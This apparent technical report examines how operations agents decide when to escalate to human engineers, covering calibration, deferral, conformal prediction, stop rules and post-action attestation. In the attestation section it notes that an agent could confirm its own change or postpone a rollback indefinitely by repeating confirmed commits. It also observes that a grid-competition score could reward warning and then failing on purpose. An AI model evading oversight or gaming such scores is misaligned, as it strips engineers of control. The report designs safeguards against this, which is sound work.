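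- Outside checks: software computes a score from things it can observe for itself, such as how many of the agent's queries succeeded.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three on difficult questions that agents answered by searching the web. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence at the end of a run averaged an AUROC of 0.85 across five models and three benchmarks. It did better than model probabilities and, in most comparisons, better than agreement among eight runs.

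However, none of the scores that could be computed halfway through a run averaged above 0.60. Agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, so their confidence in an early idea had little to do with the final answer. Agents also change hypotheses during incidents, so the system should probably use their confidence at the end of the diagnosis, just before the action. But this gives engineers little advance warning, which matters enough that a power-grid competition scored its agents on when they raised an alarm.

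*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that diagnoses Kubernetes incidents, posts its findings in the team's chat channel, and uses outside checks to label its confidence. In a prototype, the model generated its own confidence score, but the score varied between runs of the same scenario, so the developers replaced it with a fixed rule. The label now depends on the share of the assistant's queries that succeeded and on how many kinds of background material, such as runbooks and similar past incidents, matched the alert. If every query succeeds and at least two kinds match, the label is "very high".

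The rule is consistent, but it measures how much evidence the agent gathered, not whether the diagnosis is right. In a test with ten injected faults, raters judged eight diagnoses fully correct and two partly correct. Under the published rule, both partly correct diagnoses get "very high", while the three that get only "high" were all fully correct. Ten cases are too few to settle whether the label can be used as a probability, but they don't support using it that way. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers, three of whom either ignored the label under stress or considered it harmful.

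### Measuring calibration

A threshold of 0.90 works as intended only if actions with a confidence of 0.90 are right nine times in ten. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. To measure it, engineers sort past proposals into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

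ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of proposals in group *b*, and *N* is the total. Suppose an agent made 60 proposals at a confidence of 0.95 and got 48 right, and made 40 at 0.70 and got 26 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.11. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a system that always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

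An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide which proposals to review. If 90 percent of an agent's proposals are right and it reports 0.90 every time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives right and wrong proposals the same score.

Chow's rule assumes accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates have large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the effect of a constant bias. If an agent overstates its probability by 0.10, a threshold of 0.98 becomes a real threshold of 0.88. The agent would then run failovers with an expected loss of almost 12,000 to avoid a question that costs 2,000.

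Miscalibration matters when it moves a proposal's estimated probability across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### How well agents know their own limits

Language-model agents are usually overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models estimate whether coding agents built on the same models had solved 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73 percent success rate on average, but the actual rate was 35 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77 and 22 percent, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61 and 27 percent.

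Those models are no longer the latest, and the tasks were hard for them. The more recent *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents on command-line work closer to operations, such as configuring systems and managing services. The agents estimated their chances of success before they started. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two small models that can run on local hardware were off by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. A company that switches to a cheaper model can't keep its old threshold without rechecking it.

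A company can correct some of this overconfidence from its own records. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking proposals but shouldn't be read as a probability without recalibration. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. It reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 in Kaddour and colleagues' data. But the model's AUROC was only 0.58, and Platt scaling doesn't improve the ranking, so most of the corrected estimates would have to lie near the overall success rate of 35 percent. The agent would almost never reach a threshold of 0.90 and would ask nearly every time.

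Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent in text-based environments was rewarded during training when its confidence matched its eventual results. It learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. An operations agent trained this way might learn that failovers often go wrong without learning to predict which ones will.

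Even an accurate probability doesn't help if the agent applies the wrong threshold. The support agent in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) has instructions to defer customer inquiries to on-call engineers when its confidence is low, so the model effectively decides what "low" means. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Some models acted on predictions that were little better than a coin toss, while others still escalated at 90 percent accuracy. Two models from the same family could differ by 38 percentage points.

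DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 0.75 the right threshold. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 64 percent of cases, or 79 percent when it could reason at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was right almost every time. When the trained model wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Ordinary software can easily compare an accuracy figure with a threshold, so there is little reason to leave that step to the model.

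High thresholds are also hard to verify. A company needs 29 restarts in a row without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one restart in ten is wrong. For a failover threshold of 0.98, it needs 149 failovers in a row without an error. Few companies run that many in several years, and their systems change in the meantime.

### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold ignores whether a person would do better on a given case. Learning to defer trains the system to predict this too. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with the method that trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, and Madras and colleagues with including human experts' decisions in the cost function. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee.

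Suppose the agent chooses correctly in 95 percent of failover incidents and the database engineer in 99 percent. Handing the decision to the engineer saves an expected 4,000 and costs 2,000, so the agent should defer. For a storage fault that is new to both, suppose the agent is right 60 percent of the time and the engineer 55 percent. Under a confidence threshold, the agent would hand over this decision even though the engineer is slightly more likely to get it wrong.

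A simpler system learns only when to distrust the model. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, using a second model to estimate whether the first model's answer is correct. The threshold is the one that works best on held-out cases, taking into account the cost of reviewing correct answers.

Learning to defer needs records of what the agent and the engineer would each have done in the same incidents. Ordinary logs don't contain this, because engineers usually decide only the cases that the agent escalates. A company could fill the gap by asking engineers to diagnose a random sample of the other incidents without seeing the agent's answer. On-call rotas are another problem, because they change the experts' behaviour and availability every week. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis assumes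 stable conditions and that such changes would require a different model.

The information the engineer receives also matters. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) shows that an expert who would be the worse choice unaided can become the best one with the right information. Senja and colleagues' interviews contain a hint of this, where an engineer with three months at the company could use the assistant's report to work out the next step on an unfamiliar messaging system.

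### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a confidence cut-off with a known error rate, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should ask a person which of several actions to take. In operations it could work as follows.

A company collects 99 past incidents and determines the right action for each. For every incident, the agent divides its confidence among the possible actions, and the error score is 1 minus the confidence it gave the right action. The company wants a shortlist of actions that omits the right one in at most 5 percent of new incidents. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.

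Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.80. In a new incident, the shortlist then includes every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the agent gives the rollback 0.72, a restart 0.18 and every other action less, only the rollback is on the shortlist, and the agent carries it out. If it gives the rollback 0.55 and the restart 0.30, both are on the shortlist, and the agent asks an engineer to choose. It also asks an engineer when the shortlist is empty.

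If the new incident is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among them. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th old score. This holds even if the agent's confidence is inaccurate, although a poor agent will produce long shortlists and ask for help often. Ren and colleagues reached their target success rates with 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods they compared against. Their guarantee for the completed task assumes that the person always chooses correctly.

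The guarantee is an average over all incidents, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) emphasises for a related use of the method. Suppose nine incidents in ten need a restart and the rest need a failover. The shortlist could include the right action in 98 percent of restart cases but only 68 percent of failover cases and still average 95 percent. The company could calibrate failovers separately if it had enough failover cases to do so.

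The 5 percent also covers all incidents, so the error rate among the actions that the agent carries out can be higher. In 1,000 incidents, the right action might be missing from 50 shortlists. If the agent acts alone in 400 incidents and all 50 fall among them, one in eight of its actions is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes these two rates and aims to control the error rate among accepted answers.

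The larger problem is that new incidents differ from old ones. A new release can fail in ways that none of the 99 past incidents did. Engineers also write tests to prevent past incidents from recurring, which makes future incidents less like the calibration data. The method includes no check for whether its guarantee still holds.

An agent can cause such a change itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that each action an agent takes alters the situation it meets next, so a 95 percent guarantee at every step gives no guarantee for the whole run. With five independent steps, the chance that all are right could be as low as 77 percent. Ren and colleagues address this by calibrating on complete sequences and scoring each one by its least confident step.

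### Stop rules and the switch

Missing evidence is one condition that should stop an agent from acting, however confident it is. ARGUS only investigates and can't change anything, but its rules would suit an agent that can. For a container that keeps crashing, the system rejects a final report unless the agent has retrieved both the container's state and its logs. When it rejects a report, it lists what is missing, and the agent continues investigating. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent should stop investigating when the evidence separates the competing explanations, and escalate when the evidence can't. For example, if no payment instance still runs the old release, the agent has nothing to compare with the new one, and further reasoning can't supply the missing measurement.

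An agent should also stop acting when it runs out of queries or rounds of reasoning, both of which ARGUS limits in each investigation. Without a limit, an agent could keep trying until its confidence happened to pass the threshold. If a wrong diagnosis has a 10 percent chance of passing on each independent attempt, the chance of it passing at least once in five attempts is 41 percent. A failed check, such as a dry run that returns an error or a canary that doesn't recover, is another reason to stop.

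The switch to recommend mode could work in this order:

1. The agent finishes its diagnosis and submits a proposal.
2. A program outside the agent applies the stop rules.
3. The program recalibrates the confidence and compares it with the threshold for that type of action.
4. If the proposal fails either test, the program withdraws the agent's permission to execute and records the reason.
5. The program pages an engineer, who takes charge of the incident.
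6. The agent can continue to gather evidence and revise its proposal.

Besides the approval packet, the engineer needs to know why the agent stopped, what it has already changed, and whether anything is half finished. An agent that stops in the middle of a failover may leave two databases accepting payments, so it should bring the system to a safe state before stopping if it can. ARGUS records six possible reasons for ending an investigation and lists the queries that failed. Four of the six engineers found its reports too dense during an incident, and engineers asked for a one- or two-sentence summary at the top.

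The system also has to avoid switching rapidly between acting and recommending. If the threshold is 0.90 and the agent's confidence goes from 0.91 to 0.89 to 0.92 as new measurements arrive, control passes to the engineer and back. The agent might then start a rollback while the engineer is trying something else. Thermostats avoid a similar problem by using two thresholds. The agent could lose permission to act below 0.90 and regain it only above 0.95.

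A minimum time in recommend mode would also help. ARGUS uses a similar circuit breaker for its data sources, which stops querying a source after several failures in a row and tries again after a set time. But time alone is a weak reason to let an agent resume control of a live system. It is safer for the agent to stay in recommend mode until the engineer closes the incident or explicitly returns control.

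### Confident errors

An uncertainty threshold does not catch errors that the agent makes with high confidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' study of coding agents, 62 percent of the predictions for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or more. Shaikh considers such overconfidence the main obstacle to self-escalation, and shows that the extra cost depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, so a better decision rule can't make up for poorly calibrated ones.

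Asking several models isn't a dependable solution. Before work began on the coding tasks, the three models predicted the same outcome in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Asking a model to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct helped more, reducing the share of failures that received a confident prediction of success from 72 to 45 percent.

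The usual approach combines confidence with blast radius. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose sending an action to a person if it is high-impact, low-confidence or irreversible. In their example, an agent is 71 percent confident that an email requesting a transfer of 184,000 euros is fraudulent. It recommends holding the payment, and the case goes to a reviewer even though the hold is reversible. They don't claim to have validated the design in production.

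Chow's rule already accounts for impact, because a larger W raises the threshold. That isn't enough when the confidence estimate is wrong. An agent that reports a probability of 1.00 passes every threshold below 1, and Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the coding tasks averaged 99 percent. The limit on blast radius therefore has to apply regardless of confidence. At the payment company, the agent could be allowed to restart a single container when its confidence passes the threshold, while every failover goes to an engineer.

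This limits the damage from a confident error but doesn't eliminate it. The engineer may still approve the bad failover, and a reviewer who misses 86 percent of errors usually would. The estimated blast radius may also be wrong, especially if it comes from an outdated map of service dependencies. Small actions can add up, too. An agent with a mistaken diagnosis could restart all 36 payment instances one at a time without any single restart reaching the limit, so the company also needs to cap the agent's actions per hour.

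## Post-action attestation: acknowledging an automatic action before a deadline

Approval queues and uncertainty thresholds can both hold an action until a person decides, but some actions lose most of their value during the wait. When a company's main database stops, customers can't pay until a standby copy takes over, so every minute spent waiting for the on-call engineer to answer prolongs the outage.

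By 2017, Booking.com ran thousands of MySQL databases and let a program called orchestrator replace a failed master (the main copy of a database) without asking anyone first. *"MySQL High Availability tools" followup, the missing piece* (2017), a blog post about orchestrator, quotes one of the company's engineers, who reported at least one automatic failover a day and added that "people don't care about dead masters any more". Automatic failover is good for customers, but if nobody cares about failovers, people may not notice a bad one. Post-action attestation requires a named person to look at each failover soon after it happens.

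The sequence has five steps:

1. The system saves what it needs to reverse the action, and then acts.
2. It notifies a named person of what it did, why, and how to reverse it.
3. It starts a timer.
4. The person acknowledges the action, reverses it, or doesn't answer.
5. If the timer runs out, the system applies a default that the company chose in advance.

The notice resembles an approval packet, but it can include the action's actual effects instead of the agent's predictions. The timer should start when the system acts, because a wrong action does harm from then on, whether or not anyone has opened the notice.

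### Four defaults when nobody answers

Juniper network devices can apply new settings on trial. According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, the device returns to its previous settings if nobody confirms the new ones within ten minutes, or within another period set by the user.

If nobody acknowledges an automatic action by the deadline, the system can alert someone else. PagerDuty, a service that alerts on-call staff, notifies the first person at once and moves on to the next if nobody responds. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* gives a default timeout of 30 minutes, which is long for an action that may be doing harm. A company can shorten it to one minute for a single recipient, but PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies* warns that very short timeouts don't make a service more reliable and put stress on both responders. The list of people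 can repeat up to nine times. After that, the incident stays with the last person and the notifications stop, so if nobody has responded, the action stays in place.

An unacknowledged action can temporarily block further automatic ones. After a failover, orchestrator won't automatically perform another on the same group of databases for a set period, which GitHub set to one hour. Acknowledging the failover lifts the block, and a person can force another failover at any time. *What's so complicated about a master failover?* gives the reason for such blocks: if heavy load crashed the main database, it will probably crash the replacement too, and repeated failovers could use up all the standby copies. It also notes that a major power failure may require two or three failovers in a row. Because orchestrator's block expires on its own, a missing acknowledgement only delays the next automatic failover.

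A block can confuse people who missed the first event. In *Orchestrator stuck trying to failover mariadb* (2021), a user named Robert asks why orchestrator won't repair his database. The error message referred to a recent failover and included instructions for acknowledging it, but he could find no evidence of one.

One option is to record the missed deadline and do nothing more. For example, *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* describes how an Australian hospital followed up X-rays and scans after emergency patients had gone home. In the month before the hospital introduced an electronic acknowledgement system, 1,167 of 1,654 radiology reports had a documented acknowledgement. The researchers found the other 487 by going through the records afterwards. Such a record can show a company how often its staff miss deadlines, but it doesn't help with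 the incident in progress.

The right default depends on what the action did. The payment company might choose these:

| Automatic action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change a router's settings | Undo | The change may have cut off the person who should answer |
| Roll back the payment release | Call a second engineer | Undoing the rollback would bring back the memory leak |
| Fail over the database | Block further failovers and call a second engineer | Switching back could lose payments |
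| Restart one container | Record the lapse | There is little to undo and little harm to prevent |

### Confirmed commit

NETCONF, a standard protocol that software uses to change the settings of routers and other network devices, specifies the undo default precisely. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol* (RFC 6241), defines an operation called the confirmed commit. Despite its name, the commit still needs confirmation, according to a clarification in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), the official list of corrections to internet standards.

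The engineer or agent first edits a candidate configuration, a working copy that has no effect on the device. An ordinary commit makes this copy the running configuration and leaves it there. A confirmed commit also applies the copy immediately, but the device must restore the old configuration unless it receives a second, confirming commit within a time limit. The default limit is 600 seconds, and Juniper's devices accept limits from one second to about 136 years.

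Before the time runs out, several things can happen:

- **Another confirmed commit:** the timer restarts, at 600 seconds unless the sender chooses another value. The new commit can add further changes. If the confirmation never comes, the RFC Editor's clarification has the device return to its state before the first commit in the series.
- **A cancellation:** the device restores the old configuration immediately.
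- **The end of the session:** if the connection that sent the commit closes for any reason, the device restores the old configuration without waiting for the timer.
- **A reboot:** the device restores the old configuration.

The sender can change the session rule with the persist parameter, which attaches a token to the commit. The commit then survives a lost connection, though its timer keeps running, and anyone who supplies the token can confirm or cancel it from a new session. A 2019 correction, which the RFC Editor lists as verified, also allows a device to continue the procedure after a reboot if the commit had a token.

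Suppose an engineer needs to change the address at which she reaches a router. Even a correct change will break her connection, so without a token the router would revert it. A token lets her confirm the change after reconnecting at the new address. If she mistyped the address, she can't reconnect, but the router returns to the old address after ten minutes and she can try again. Without an automatic undo, somebody might have to travel to the router.

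The design suits this kind of change for two reasons. The router holds both the old settings and the timer, so it can undo the change without outside contact. A missing confirmation is also evidence that something is wrong, because the confirmation has to travel over the connection that the change may have broken. After a database failover, a missing confirmation usually means only that the engineer is busy or asleep.

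YumaWorks' *How to use the confirmed commit procedure in RESTCONF* describes a version for RESTCONF, a related protocol that uses ordinary web requests. This version requires the token, presumably because web requests don't share a lasting session, and its default time limit is 300 seconds.

The confirming commit can contain new changes, which become permanent without a trial period. On devices that store their startup settings separately, somebody also has to copy the confirmed configuration there, or the next reboot will load the old one. An undo can erase changes that colleagues made in the meantime, so Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration before starting.

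A confirming commit shows that its sender can still reach the device. It doesn't show that customers' traffic gets through or that a person has looked at the change, since an agent can confirm its own change. On Juniper's devices, an agent could also postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit. To use this mechanism for attestation, a company could have a separate program send the commit, keep the token, and confirm only after a named engineer has acknowledged the change. The program should reach the device by the same route as the engineers, or it could confirm a change that has cut off their access.

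### Deriving the deadline

A longer deadline leaves wrong changes in place for longer but reverts fewer good changes for lack of an answer. Suppose a change is wrong with probability q and does harm h per minute until the device reverts it. Reverting a good change does harm R, because engineers have to work out why it disappeared and make it again. If answer times follow an exponential distribution with mean m minutes, the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the engineer has already taken, and the probability of no answer by the deadline T is exp(−T/m).

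A wrong change in this model cuts off access, so nobody can confirm or cancel it and the harm lasts for all T minutes. The expected cost is:

C(T) = qhT + (1 − q)R·exp(−T/m)

The first term rises with T and the second falls. The total is least where its slope is zero:

qh − (1 − q)(R/m)·exp(−T/m) = 0

Solving for T gives:

T = m·ln((1 − q)R / (mqh))

Suppose 2 percent of changes are wrong (q = 0.02), a wrong change costs $500 a minute (h), undoing a good one costs $3,000 (R), and answers take five minutes on average (m). The best deadline is then 5 × ln(2,940 / 50), or about 20 minutes.

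| Deadline | Good changes undone | Expected harm from wrong changes | Expected cost of undoing good ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 37% | $50 | $1,082 | $1,132 |
| 10 minutes | 14% | $100 | $398 | $498 |
| 20 minutes | 2% | $200 | $54 | $254 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | $300 | $7 | $307 |
| 60 minutes | almost none | $600 | almost nothing | $600 |

NETCONF's default deadline of ten minutes would cost this company about twice as much as the best deadline. The company doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm, h, because doubling it shortens the best deadline by only three and a half minutes. The answer time, m, matters more, because doubling it to ten minutes raises the best deadline to about 34 minutes.

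At $30,000 of harm per minute, the formula gives a negative deadline, so the company shouldn't make the change if it has to wait five minutes for an answer. If an engineer is already at the keyboard and answers in 30 seconds on average, the best deadline is a little over a minute.

Real answer times often have a longer tail than the exponential distribution. *Push notifications for critical labs results* looked at how long a hospital laboratory took to report dangerous results to doctors. Most calls took less than ten minutes, but many took longer, often because the technician had called the wrong doctor or nobody called back. If one in ten notices to the payment company's engineers never gets an answer, the best deadline stays at about 20 minutes but the expected cost rises from $254 to $542. A longer deadline wouldn't get those notices answered, so the company would do better to notify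 a second person.

The formula also doesn't apply when engineers keep their access. Suppose the engineer who answers always recognises a wrong change and reverses it by hand. With the same figures, the expected cost then falls towards $50 as the deadline gets longer, so it would be best to have no automatic undo. The case for automatic undo is strongest when a wrong change can prevent engineers from answering.

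### What an action needs to be reversible

A router can return to its old settings easily because they form one complete file. Most operations are harder to reverse. STRATUS, one of the two systems with authority to act in Zhao and colleagues' audit, shows what an agent needs in order to undo its work on a cloud service. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turn the conditions behind its safety guarantee into three working rules:

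- Only one agent can change the system at a time. Otherwise, undoing one agent's work could erase another's.
- Every action must have an undo that restores the recorded state exactly. STRATUS refuses actions that lack one or replaces them. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
- Each repair attempt contains at most 20 commands, which limits how long it lasts and how complicated it can get.

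STRATUS records the state of the system, runs the commands, and then measures severity, which is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. It keeps the change unless severity has risen or the system has crashed, in which case an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the most recent.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an attempt to install a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and undoing the attempt brings it back to 15. Their guarantee covers the system before and after each attempt, but not during it, so customers would still experience a severity of 30.

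Chen and colleagues tested how much undo helps on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, using GPT-4o, now an old model. STRATUS solved nine. It solved three when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and two when it had a single attempt. The sample is small, and a stronger model would probably need fewer retries. The result still makes sense, because a failed repair often leaves the system in a worse state for the next attempt. With undo and retries, STRATUS took an average of about 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

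STRATUS uses measurements to decide, without a person, whether to undo a change. The payment company could combine this with attestation, so that software reverses any change that clearly makes things worse and the engineer looks for problems the measurements miss, such as failing refunds.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult when an action involves an application's own data or contact with the outside world. The payment company can't unsend an email, and once it has charged a card it can only issue a refund, which engineers call a compensating action. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each agent task an identifier and recording everything the task writes in every system it touches. To undo the task, software would restore a saved version where the system keeps one and run a compensating action where it doesn't.

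An undo can also cause new harm. When the main database fails, orchestrator uses only the data on the standby copies, so the new main database may lack the last few payments. It then begins to accept new payments, and switching back would lose those as well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, describes two other dangers of restoring a saved state. The agent may repeat an action, such as charging a customer, or regain a permission that was supposed to expire. The survey found rollback in 27 of 435 works, and none of them measured how well systems recovered.

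In security work, undoing an automatic action may restore a dangerous state. Suppose an agent disconnects a server that an attacker controls, and the engineer is asleep and misses the deadline to acknowledge it. An automatic undo would reconnect the attacker, so the default should be to call someone else.

### What a signature attests

An engineer who acknowledges an automatic failover could mean any of three things:

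- I saw it: the notice reached me.
- I judged it right: I looked at the evidence and think the failover should stand.
- I answer for it: I accept responsibility for leaving it in place.

A bare click proves only the first, and only if the engineer has a personal login. Orchestrator accepts acknowledgements from bots, which don't prove even that. In PagerDuty, an acknowledgement means that somebody is working on the incident. It stops the notifications but doesn't resolve the incident, so an engineer woken at night may click just to stop the phone from ringing. *Repeating acknowledged escalations*, a guide from the alerting company incident.io, describes a setting that can start calling people again if the alert is still active some time after the acknowledgement.

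To record the engineer's judgement of the failover, the form has to include a question about it, for example with three possible answers: "keep it", "reverse it" or "can't tell". The form could also require the current rate of failed payments, which the engineer would have to look up and the system could check. An engineer can still copy the number without thinking about it, so a correct number is evidence of a judgement but not proof. If the engineer answers "can't tell", the system should send the notice to the next person and keep the timer running.

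To answer for an automatic action, a person needs authority over the service, the ability to reverse the action, and enough time to assess it. A new engineer without permission to switch databases can attest that they saw the failover, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for not reversing it.

Acknowledging a notice takes seconds, but judging a failover may take an hour, so the two need separate deadlines. The company could ask for an acknowledgement within five minutes and a judgement by the end of the shift.

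### Retrospective approval of emergency changes

Companies already approve some changes after making them, such as emergency changes, which staff make without the usual approval because waiting would do too much harm. EU rules for financial firms, available on EUR-Lex, require firms to have procedures for documenting, reassessing and approving these changes afterward, including temporary workarounds. The people who approve changes must be independent of those who request and carry them out. Firms must also limit shared accounts so that they can trace each action to a person.

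Retrospective approval and attestation both let the action run first, but attestation has a deadline, usually of minutes, and a default that takes effect if no one acknowledges the action in time. The EU article on changes sets no deadline for retrospective approval and doesn't require a firm to undo a change that is never approved. Some reviews have deadlines but are much slower. North American grid companies, for example, have 120 days to review whether protection equipment acted correctly.

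Reviewers can judge an emergency change better with more time. A week later, they can read the full timeline, question the people involved and find out whether customers lost payments. By then, however, other changes may depend on the emergency change, and reversing it could take days of work. Reviewers may approve a poor change because undoing it would be too much work.

The payment company could use both a quick check and a later review. The on-call engineer would check within minutes that payments work after an automatic failover. The following week, a database specialist who doesn't run the automation would decide whether the failover was justified and whether to change the rule that triggered it. Without the quick check, a bad failover could lose payments for days. A rule that triggers needless failovers could stay in use for months without the later review, because payments work after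 each failover and the engineer has no reason to object.

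## Simulated tests of automation that asks for help

Researchers can test whether an agent asks for help in time by letting it fail in a simulator, where a blackout harms nobody. In 2021, RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, organised the first large test of this kind on infrastructure. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition, which attracted 100 participants.

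The agents ran a simulated grid that covered about a third of a standard test network. Each of the 24 test scenarios lasted a week and advanced in five-minute steps. An agent could disconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change how much the power plants produced. If a line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically and its power shifted to other lines, which could start a cascade. A programmed opponent also disconnected a line about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. A scenario ended in a blackout as soon as any demand went unmet.

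When an agent had low confidence in its own actions, it could send an alarm to an imaginary operator and name one of three areas of the grid. The alarm had no effect on the simulation and the agent stayed in control without help, so the competition tested only whether agents could detect in time that they were about to fail.

### The attention budget and the score

If alarms were free, an agent could send one at every step and never miss a failure. The organisers therefore gave the operator an attention budget, α. Each alarm costs 1, and the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. A day has 288 steps, so at each step:

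- after an alarm, α becomes α − 1
- otherwise, α becomes α + 1.5/288, but never more than 3

An agent can send an alarm only if it has enough budget left. With a full budget it could send three in a row, but it would then have to wait 16 hours to send another.

An agent that survived the week received an alarm score of 100. If it failed, the score depended on its best alarm. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before the blackout, which gave an operator time to study the problem. Alarms in the last 10 minutes came too late to count, and alarms more than an hour ahead were not selective enough. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid the other 70 percent.

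A perfectly timed warning of a blackout earned the same alarm score as avoiding the blackout. This could have led agents to warn and then fail on purpose, but Marot and colleagues saw no sign of it. An agent that raised a needless alarm lost some of its budget but no points.

### An error in the published formula

For a valid alarm, Marot and colleagues print a penalty that grows in proportion to the timing error:

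S = 100 × (1 − Δ/25) × F

Δ is the number of minutes by which the alarm missed the 35-minute mark. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. Their own results don't fit this formula. They fit a squared penalty, with F equal to 2/3 for the wrong area:

S = 100 × (1 − (Δ/25)²) × F

| Alarm before blackout | Δ | Linear formula, wrong area | Squared formula, wrong area | Published score |
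|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 15 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 minutes | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 minutes | 5 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 minutes | 10 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

Even if the agents named the right area, the linear formula would give 20, 40, 100, 80 and 60, which still doesn't match the table. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, a related reward for training agents in the same simulator, also squares the timing error. Marot and colleagues kept both the linear formula and the table in the 2022 journal version. Anyone who trains an agent on the printed formula will penalise small timing errors too heavily, because an alarm that is 10 minutes off will lose 40 percent of its score instead of 16 percent.

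### What the best agents did

The two best agents, which competed as Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each survived 16 of the 24 weeks.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Valid warnings before blackouts | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
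| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Alarms account for 6.2 of the 9.8 points between them, even after the weighting. The exact alarm scores are somewhat uncertain, because the published results for the individual scenarios average about 55 and 41, and Marot and colleagues don't explain why these averages differ from the scores.

In the failed scenarios, the agents sent an alarm before every blackout, including the seven that counted as unwarned. In six of those seven, the last alarm came 10 minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. This often happened after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. In the seventh, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and had no budget left for another.

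Xd_silly got through the same crisis with four actions. It then ran the grid until about 90 minutes before the end of the week, when it failed too. However, it had saved enough budget to send a valid warning 20 minutes before the failure. The agents differed mainly in when they sent alarms. SupremaciaChina reacted quickly to any overload, while Xd_silly first searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would remove the overload and sent an alarm only if it found none.

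Both agents were poor at predicting where the trouble would start. Eight of their nine valid warnings scored only two thirds of the available points, which means they did not single out the right area. An operator who trusted such a warning might spend much of the 35 minutes studying the wrong part of the grid. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

### Why better action makes failure harder to foresee

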